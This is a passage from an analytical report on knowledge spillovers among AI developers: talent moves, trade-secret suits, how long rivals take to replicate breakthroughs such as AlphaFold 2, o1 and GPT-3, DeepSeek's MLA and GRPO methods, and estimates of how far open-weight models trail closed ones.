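Money and compute are the main rival explanations. Meta expected to invest between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025, according to Gizmodo, with data centers and AI hiring driving its costs. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes how Meta trained the October 2026 model of that name at a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power. Later models are harder to credit to knowledge that recruits brought with them in the summer of 2025. Even Muse Spark competed with models that the recruits' former employers finished after they left, so Meta must also have relied on its own research, published work or later recruits.

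Meta caught up but did not take the lead in the following months. In August 2026, its updated model scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 61 (*Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). Artificial Analysis had revised the index by then, and the original Muse Spark scored only 43 on the new version. This fits the idea that hiring helps a company learn what its rivals already know more than it helps the company get ahead of them. The case is unusual, though, because few companies that are behind can spend as much as Meta.

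Meta also lost knowledge during its hiring drive. Gizmodo cited a count of at least eight departures from the superintelligence team within about two months of its launch, and some longtime Meta employees went to OpenAI.

### Trade-secret suits

The main lawsuit between frontier developers over departing staff is xAI's case against OpenAI. xAI first sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025, alleging that Li had admitted stealing trade secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. According to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and wanted Li's knowledge of the technique. xAI's revised complaint relied mainly on a talk Li gave during OpenAI's hiring process.

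Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. She dismissed the amended version on June 15 and did not allow xAI to amend it again. Lin held that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in July.

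OpenAI may still have learned from its recruits despite the dismissal. xAI failed because it did not plausibly allege that OpenAI itself had taken or used xAI's secrets. California courts have held that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. OpenAI's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025) objected that xAI was relying on "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone who takes a similar job at a competitor is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California does not recognize that theory, so a developer there cannot use it to keep a researcher from joining a rival.

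Even a company that could prove its trade secrets were stolen might struggle to prove that a competitor used them. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, raises this problem. A finished model consists of billions of numbers, and an outsider can rarely tell from them which training methods produced it. In xAI's case against OpenAI, the court never had to consider this question because the case ended before xAI could examine OpenAI's internal records.

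Apple's suit against OpenAI involves many more people but concerns consumer devices, not frontier models. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI and two former Apple employees had misappropriated its secrets. OpenAI filed counterclaims on November 27, saying that 400 people had left Apple to join OpenAI and that one of them had returned to Apple after six months with confidential plans for OpenAI's devices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2026). Each company denies the other's allegations.

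Lawsuits are a poor measure of the size of spillovers. They mostly concern files that someone allegedly copied, while an experienced researcher can legally bring a rival years of judgment about how to train models. A developer has little reason to sue over knowledge that the law does not protect.

### When a developer pauses

Researchers who want to train larger models might leave for rivals during a pause. According to Axios, some top researchers worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI automates more of their work. These researchers may be particularly unwilling to wait six months.

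A pause might also persuade some employees to stay, or attract new ones. Some of the employees who signed the petition for a framework to slow development might prefer to work for a company that had acted on their concerns. The petition is weak evidence of what the people with the most valuable knowledge of training would do.

Google DeepMind offers some indirect evidence, although it restricted publication rather than training. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI. In Zeki's data, DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to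 publish.

The staff Nolan interviewed gave several other reasons for the departures, including large offers from rivals, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. DeepMind imposed the rules to protect its commercial advantage, and researchers might be more patient with a restriction meant to make AI safer. They might be less patient with one that stopped their training runs altogether.

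If researchers left a company that had paused, their effect on the frontier would depend on where they went. Several senior Google researchers, including its chief scientist Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to found a startup, Discovery Loop. A startup may need years to obtain the compute a frontier developer already has, so researchers who founded one would probably speed up the frontier less, at least initially, than those who joined the paused company's closest rival.

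In the earlier example, company B gained 7 points instead of its usual 10 while company A paused for six months, and the frontier was 3.8 months late. If B hires some of A's researchers during the pause and gains one more point as a result, the frontier is 3.2 months late. A may also find it harder to catch up when it resumes training, because some of the people who knew how to run the training now work for B.

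## How long rivals take to reproduce a breakthrough

After one AI developer shows something new, others often show something similar within months. This delay is called the replication lag. Rivals may be quick only because they have something to copy, so a short lag does not prove that they would soon have done the same thing without the first developer.

### When the clock starts and stops

Measuring the lag between a breakthrough and a rival's reproduction of it requires a start date, an end date and a standard for what counts as a match. The start date can be when the first developer has a working system, announces the result, or publishes the method. The end date can be when the rival has a working system or makes one public. A match might require the same method, the same score on the same test, or just a system of the same kind.

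The first developer's lead is the time between the date it had a working system and the date a rival did. The time rivals take to copy a result starts when they first hear of it, possibly through a rumor long before the announcement. Outsiders usually know only the public dates, which also depend on when each company chose to release.

Replication lag is the time rivals take to reproduce a particular advance, so it differs from the capability gap, which compares developers' overall levels. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put one open-weight model 93 days behind the best proprietary models' scores in December 2026, but a developer can close such a gap without reproducing any particular method.

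### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily won CASP14, a blind test of predicting protein shapes from amino acid sequences. DeepMind outlined its main ideas at the conference but did not publish the full method until July 15, 2021. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), published the same day, presented RoseTTAFold, an academic system that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Its lead authors worked at the University of Washington, whose group had come second at CASP14.

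Epoch AI gives the lag as about seven months, roughly the time from DeepMind's announcement to the RoseTTAFold paper. Other dates give quite different answers:

| Start date | Until RoseTTAFold entered public testing (May 15, 2021) | Until its paper appeared (July 15, 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind uses AlphaFold 2 for its CASP14 entries (summer 2020) | At least 8 months | At least 10 months |
| CASP14 results come out (November 30, 2020) | 5.5 months | 7.5 months |
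| DeepMind publishes the method (July 15, 2021) | 2 months early | Same day |

The academics knew the outline of AlphaFold 2 from the conference. It worked directly from lists of related protein sequences and used attention, the mechanism behind modern language models, to relate distant parts of a protein. It passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances within the protein, then refined the positions of the atoms. DeepMind had trained all parts of the system together. The academics did not know the exact architecture or the details of its training.

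Baek and colleagues therefore tried many ways of combining these ideas. Their first successful network already did considerably better than their own CASP14 system. They got their best results after adding a part that worked on three-dimensional coordinates alongside the sequences and distances, whereas AlphaFold 2 worked on coordinates only at a later stage. So although they had learned a lot from DeepMind, they had not copied a complete design.

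Whether RoseTTAFold matched AlphaFold 2 is debatable. On the CASP14 proteins, it scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how closely a predicted shape fits the real one, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent, according to numbers that Epoch AI read off published charts. If a match requires an equal score, RoseTTAFold had still not caught up in July 2021. The two systems also ran under different conditions. DeepMind reported using several chips for days on individual predictions, while RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes on one chip for most proteins.

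Epoch AI estimates that training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for the academics' RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10²¹ for DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold estimate is based on the academics' report of four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, and it implies that the chips ran at their ordinary 16-bit speed. The V100 also has special circuits for AI that are about four times as fast. If the academics used those circuits equally efficiently, RoseTTAFold took more than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it is unclear whether they needed less compute than DeepMind.

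### OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. It was the first reasoning model, and it was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and that more training and more thinking time both helped. It kept most other details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Several companies nevertheless released reasoning models over the next six months:

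| Model | Developer | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k0-math | Moonshot AI | November 16, 2024 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 28, 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 24 |

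DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI's o1 can be defensibly measured in at least three ways. DeepSeek's preview model came out ten weeks after o1-preview and performed comparably, according to the newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed*. The full R1 came 19 weeks after o1-preview. But DeepSeek compared R1 with a stronger version of o1, released on December 17, only five weeks before R1. In the company's own results, summarized in Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced*, R1 was about level with that version overall and slightly ahead on three tests. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had previewed a better model, o3, so DeepSeek was still behind.

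Anthropic was the last company in the table to release a reasoning model, but it may have been one of the first to build one. In a footnote to Epoch AI's essay, the author mentions a rumor, heard by word of mouth and judged plausible, that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The rumor doesn't specify whether Anthropic had a small experiment or a model as good as o1. If it is true, Anthropic's lag was about two weeks measured to its reproduction of the method and 24 weeks measured to its release of a model.

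The start date is uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than the public dates suggest. Rivals may also have had early warning, because Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023 and on its continuation under the name Strawberry in July 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and offers a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. This tenfold difference doesn't show how much less compute it takes to copy a method than to invent it. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute, in which case most of the difference would come from the underlying language models. The estimates also leave out failed experiments, which are a large part of what a copier hopes to avoid.

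### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, in May 2020. According to the case studies in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, and Meta completed the first successful replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, after 23 months.

DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders would have believed it had not caught up. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months. Gopher also does not meet the study's strict definition of a replication, which requires an identical architecture and performance within 2 percent of the original. Depending on the definition, the lag in reproducing GPT-3 was seven months, about a year and a half, or almost two years.

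Meta's work on OPT-175B took an estimated 78 days, so most of the 23-month lag had passed before the project began. By then, training such a model was much cheaper, partly because of better chips. The final training run cost Meta about $1.7 million in compute, compared with about $12 million for GPT-3.

Compute and expertise were the main obstacles for most organizations, but DeepMind and Google already had plenty of both. They seem to have lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making them larger would bring such predictable gains. Rethink Priorities therefore ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that did most to speed up the development of similar models.

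### Mythos and GPT-5.5

In a 2026 case, the lag was much shorter. In April Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it to only about 40 organizations. Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. On April 30 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos in three. No earlier model had completed it. GPT-5.5 also did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

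With only ten attempts each, two successes and three are practically the same result. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reports that this version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI had therefore matched the early April version of Mythos, but perhaps not the version Anthropic had a few weeks later.

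OpenAI almost certainly did not build GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a training run, and a company also needs time to prepare the run and test the model, so OpenAI must have been well into development already. It may have learned from Anthropic earlier, for example through former employees, but the announcement probably contributed little. Anthropic evidently misjudged how close its competitor was.

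### Three reasons for a short lag

A rival may follow quickly because it learned the method, because it learned only that the result was possible, or because it was already close. The four-minute mile, a popular example of the second, could also be an example of the third. Roger Bannister ran the first one in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. But Landy had already run the mile several times in just over four minutes and two seconds, so he might soon have broken four minutes without Bannister's example.

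Each explanation predicts different evidence and a different loss for the rival if the original had never appeared:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What the rival would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| It learned the method | Work begins after details get out, and the design repeats arbitrary choices | The time needed to find the method |
| It learned that the result was possible | Staff and compute increase after the news, but the method differs | The time before it would have made the same bet |
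| It was already close | Projects, papers or training runs date from before the news | Little or nothing |

The reasons can overlap. The RoseTTAFold team were the runners-up, had seen that far better predictions were possible, and had an outline of the method. They almost certainly used the outline, because their paper lists DeepMind's ideas and describes experiments with combinations of them. We can't determine from the paper how long the team would have taken without the outline.

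Some public evidence suggests that rivals were already close to o1 when it was released. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) traces the research behind reasoning models back four years. DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method for mathematical problems in February 2024, seven months before o1, and later used it to train R1, so it did not get that part of R1 from o1.

On the other hand, most of that research was public before September 2024, and the rush of reasoning models came only afterwards. Wolfe's *Demystifying Reasoning Models* describes Google's model as a response to o1, and Hu's *Exploring OpenAI O1 Model Replication* (2024) treats the models from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba as replications. These are outsiders' interpretations, but the timing fits the idea that o1's release led companies to spend much more on an approach they had been trying on a small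 scale.

Dated internal records would be far better evidence than papers, which prove that someone had an idea by a certain date but not that the company would have paid to try it at full scale. If DeepSeek's records showed a reasoning project with the same staff and compute in August 2024 as in October, the announcement of o1 would have made little difference. If the project had instead received ten times as much compute in the week after the announcement, o1 probably mattered a great deal, even if DeepSeek's researchers had worked out every technique themselves.

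Later companies had much more to copy because DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of its training. The release set off another wave of replications, and Meta reportedly formed special teams to study the model, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*. A model that appeared in mid-2025 might therefore have been prompted by OpenAI's o1 but built with DeepSeek's method, and measuring its lag only from o1 would hide DeepSeek's contribution.

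The same three explanations apply to the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem, but that after hearing of his work with Levent Alpöge, it switched to a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. If so, OpenAI learned where to look. Altman, quoted by Axios, says the rumor only made the company curious whether its own model "could do it too". If the jump in its model's performance was the main reason it succeeded, OpenAI was already close.

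The instructions that OpenAI gave its agents, with dates, could show whether it changed direction after hearing the rumor. They would not settle whether the pair's data helped OpenAI. The company says it did not look at their data during the effort, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

If the rumor came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, it was not quite true, since they had solved only related problems by then. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes their own stronger Navier–Stokes result, which followed only on November 20. A false belief that a rival has succeeded can apparently motivate a developer as much as a true one can.

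### Fast copiers can be completely dependent

A short lag does not imply a small dependence share. Suppose company B matches a discovery by company A two months after hearing of it. B gained nothing from A if it would have finished in those two months anyway, but it saved a year if it would have needed 14 months on its own.

The difference matters a great deal during a pause. Suppose B is one month behind A, discovers nothing itself, and copies each of A's advances within a month. If A stops for six months, B catches up in the first month and then has nothing left to copy. It makes one month of progress instead of six, so its dependence share is 83 percent. The pause delays the frontier by six months. Someone who knew only the lag might have predicted a one-month delay, because A was only one month ahead.

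Calculating a dependence share from a lag requires knowing how long the rival would have taken alone. In a rare attempt to estimate something close to this, Rethink Priorities looked at GPT-3. It estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance grows with scale, anyone else would have needed about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. The 90 percent range is one to 18 months.

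Even this estimate leaves unclear how much time OpenAI's papers saved DeepMind. If DeepMind would have discovered the scaling laws on its own after six months and then needed another seven to build Gopher, the papers saved it six months. But if it would have had a model as good as GPT-3 after six months, they saved it little or no time, since Gopher took seven months even with the papers. The estimate is also one researcher's judgment, though a well-informed one.

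A long lag can be equally misleading. A company that works alone and slowly may reach the same result two years later without borrowing anything, in which case its dependence share is zero.

### Simultaneous discovery

Sometimes two groups make the same discovery at almost the same time. Hall, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, reports a case from July 2026. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, proved that an efficient form of unclonable encryption exists. Unclonable encryption encrypts a message in a quantum state so that nobody can split it into two copies that both reveal the message once the key is known. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai of the University of California proved the same result separately. The two preprints were submitted three hours apart and went online on the same day.

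If Ragavan had given up, the result would still have appeared that day. A developer in his position would be dispensable, at least for that discovery. Yet if he had published two weeks earlier, Ananth and Sahai's proof might have looked like an unusually fast replication, and outsiders would have needed the researchers' notes to know that it did not rely on his.

Independent work can still have a common source. Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at a talk in Berkeley that month, though Ragavan had also tried the problem without success a couple of years before. Both teams used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and credited it with the central ideas. Ragavan checked on the model every two hours and redirected it when necessary, while the other team ran it in a system built to propose and criticize solutions.

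Neither team needed the other's work, but both may have depended on OpenAI's model. If OpenAI had released it six months later, both proofs would probably have come later too, unless another developer's model could have found them. Similarly, a delay in publishing research could slow all the frontier developers that draw on it.

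## What open-weight releases pass on, and how far open models trail

An open-weight release usually passes on more of a developer's work than a paper or a former employee can. Outsiders can also measure how far its developer is behind the leaders by running it on the same tests as closed models, which customers can use only through services their developers control. Most measurements in 2026 put the best open models between two and ten months behind. Even an exact figure would not measure how much the followers depend on the leaders.

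### What a release contains

Anyone who builds on an open-weight model saves the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The weights are most useful to companies that are behind. OpenAI has little reason to build on a model weaker than its own, but it may still want to know how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with so little compute.

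Developers usually publish a technical report with the weights, and some add software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland went further and released its model's weights, data and training code.

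A release also attracts research by outsiders. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) says that when Meta's Llama was the best open model, researchers in the United States and China experimented on it, and their findings influenced later models. Alibaba's Qwen has since taken over that role.

### Two methods from DeepSeek

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are easy to follow through other companies' technical reports.

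Multi-head latent attention (MLA) appeared with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. A language model normally stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each piece of text it has processed, so that it can use them later. These lists take up a lot of memory when the text is long. MLA compresses them into one much shorter list and stores only that. DeepSeek reported that the model needed 93 percent less memory for keys and values than an earlier DeepSeek model.

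Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 described a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's, including MLA. Moonshot halved the number of attention heads, which look up earlier text in parallel, from DeepSeek's 128 to 64 because its experiments indicated that this would reduce accuracy only slightly and save a lot of computation on long texts. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, adopted a later DeepSeek attention method in its GLM-5 model less than five months after DeepSeek released the method.

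GRPO is the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published in February 2024 and later used for R1. The standard method at the time needed a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well the model would do on a problem. With GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and the training program compares the answers with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

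Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The developer doesn't need the second network.

Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen mathematics models in September 2024. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published an improved version called DAPO, along with their code and data. An open-weight Qwen model trained with DAPO scored 50 percent on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47 percent with the same model and twice as many training steps. In June 2025, Mistral reported training Magistral Medium with a modified GRPO that included a change from DAPO. Mistral kept that model's weights closed, so a closed model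 had benefited from open work at two other companies.

Frontier developers probably borrow in the same way, but they rarely describe their training, so there is little public evidence. According to Epoch AI, they still follow the academic literature, which is one sign of their interest.

Moonshot's use of MLA in Kimi K2 does not show that it depended on MLA. It could have used the grouped-query attention in Llama 3, which was already public, and accepted higher memory use. Moonshot's report does not indicate how much later or worse Kimi K2 would have been without MLA.

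### How to compute a capability gap

A capability gap is the number of months between when the leading group reaches a level of capability and when another group does. Computing it requires a scale for measuring capability, the release dates of both groups' models, and a rule for what counts as the same level.

Epoch AI's scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each benchmark on it has a difficulty and a slope. In the usual form of such a statistical model:

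expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, which puts models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026, with an ECI score of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scores 153.5. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi's score by November 18, which puts Kimi at least 153 days behind. The gap is 256 days if measured from GPT-5, which Kimi only slightly surpassed. If closed models had improved steadily between those two releases, they would have reached 151.6 in late September,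 208 days before Kimi.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, wider than the difference between many successive releases. In its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI therefore says an open model has caught up with an older closed model if it beats that model in at least 5 percent of random resamples of the benchmark results. It makes this comparison for every day in the period and averages the gaps.

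All these gaps are backward-looking. A forward-looking gap is the time followers will need to reach today's best model, and it can be much longer. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap between Chinese and American models at 4.4 to 5.3 months. In the same analysis, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview almost nine months after its April announcement. Mythos had no effect on the backward-looking figure because Kimi K3 was far below its level. A leader can therefore make a large advance without immediately changing the published gap.

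### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

Epoch AI has published three estimates of the gap between open and closed models since October 2025:

| Published | Scale and period | Time gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months | 7 points |
| May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of ECI, latest models | 6 to 7 months | 11 points |

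These figures do not establish that the gap is growing. Epoch AI's more exact estimate in October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which easily includes the later estimate of four months. Epoch AI had also changed how it averaged the gaps. The gap has also varied widely around its long-run average. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

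The May 2026 score gap of eight points has a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. The time gap would have been six months instead of four if Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be strictly higher. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points correspond to almost seven months, which is rough support for the longer figure. Mozilla reported in September that the score gap had shrunk to five points after Kimi K3, which is a little over four months at the same rate.

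The cybersecurity estimate covers a narrower set of skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and Mythos Preview (165, released in April). Part of the estimated gap is the time that passed after Z.ai finished its model. When the company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), the same comparison would have given a gap of about four to five months.

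Tests of earlier open models gave a similar range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on short tasks that test particular skills, but on AISI's 32-step simulated attack it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

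The newest estimate, published by Raschka on December 3, 2026, uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap had grown to 93 days by December 3 only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The leading open models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is now also largely a gap between China and the United States. The two gaps are not identical, because Alibaba, for example, keeps its best models closed.

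### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On Artificial Analysis' main index, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier, less than a third of the gap on ECI. scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of that index, and Kimi K3 was especially good at programming.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found a similar contrast. The gap on the main index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight-line projection had it reaching zero on December 3, 2026. But the average gap across 18 of the same firm's benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Raschka's estimate for December 3 still put the gap at three months on a related index.

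Developers may also train their models to score well on popular public tests. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot easily get, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimates of the lag may be too low.

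Part of that difference may come from how the models are tested. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models so that the developers do not see the questions. A badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some open models also do well on private tests. GLM-5.2 came third on a set of 91 unpublished office tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5, according to Towards AI's *TAI #210*.

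Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that it had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models were catching up twice as fast with each generation. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents.

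The findings are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match one landmark model, and closed models had moved well beyond Opus 4.5 by the time Kimi K2.6 overtook it. The measured lag also depends on the landmark chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on their tests, and an open model took six months to pass it.

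None of these figures include models that companies have finished but not released, such as GPT-4 in the months before its launch. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Claude Fable 5, a model related to Mythos, was publicly released 114 days after Mythos finished training, if that training ended in mid-February 2026. Z.ai, which was also worried about misuse, planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If closed developers typically wait three months longer than open ones to release a finished model, a four-month gap between public releases means open developers are seven months behind.

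### What a steady gap cannot show

Like a short replication lag, a four-month gap that lasts for years doesn't show how much the followers depend on the leaders. The followers may copy everything, or they may do all their own research at the same speed as the leaders, having started four months later. If the leaders stopped for a year, followers who copied would catch up after four months and then stall, while independent followers would end the year eight months ahead. The published gap would be the same in both cases until the followers caught up.

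Cloutier and colleagues lean toward copying as the explanation. In their account, a leading company makes an advance, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance. The timing fits that account, but it would also fit if the followers had already been working on the same idea. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

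A sudden advance by the leaders can help show whether followers are copying them or progressing independently. Followers who copy should speed up some months later, while independent ones should continue at their old pace and fall further behind. Mythos Preview was such an advance. According to Epoch AI, it was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. Six months after its announcement, no open model had matched it on Epoch AI's cybersecurity scale.

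That could mean the followers were progressing on their own. But Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so rivals had little chance to learn from it. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically for cybersecurity, according to Axios, perhaps because Mythos had shown how much was possible. A better test would compare the followers' rate of progress on cybersecurity before and after April 2026 with their progress in areas where no leader had jumped ahead.

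If followers had relied mainly on the leaders' papers, they should have fallen behind as the leaders grew more secretive and published less. ECI shows no clear sign of this, although the 17-benchmark comparison does. The followers may have replaced the papers with other sources, such as recruits, one another's open releases, or distillation, which is one reason the gap stays small. Lambert observes that Chinese companies deliberately build on each other's published innovations, so they could depend heavily on other developers but only a little on the American leaders.

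The gap also compares open models with whichever closed model is best, so it is of little use for judging the effect of a pause by one closed developer. In late October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 169 points on ECI, and Google's scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. At the recent rate of progress, a three-point gain takes about two and a half months. If Anthropic had paused then, OpenAI and Google would have mattered more to the frontier than any open-weight developer.

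### Ten times less compute

Compute is the main rival explanation for a steady gap. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. If both sides increase their compute at the same rate, the gap can stay steady without any copying.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how large that gap should be. Suppose capability depends only on training compute, and every company's compute grows fourfold a year. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be 20 months behind, the time it takes compute to grow tenfold. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, in line with the estimate by Mertens and colleagues, and that every company gets those methods at once. The gap would then be 11 months.

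Most estimates of the actual gap are shorter than 11 months, so followers seem to be closer than their compute alone would put them, though compute can explain why the gap is steady. The 11-month figure already assumes that followers receive new methods without delay, and some of those methods presumably come from the leaders.

Kimi K2.5, for example, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about one-eleventh of GPT-5's compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Threefold yearly efficiency gains would explain a factor of only about 1.7 over that period, which leaves a factor of nearly seven. Moonshot's own ideas, borrowed ideas, distillation and training aimed at public tests could all have contributed to the rest. OpenAI may also have used more compute for GPT-5 than it needed.

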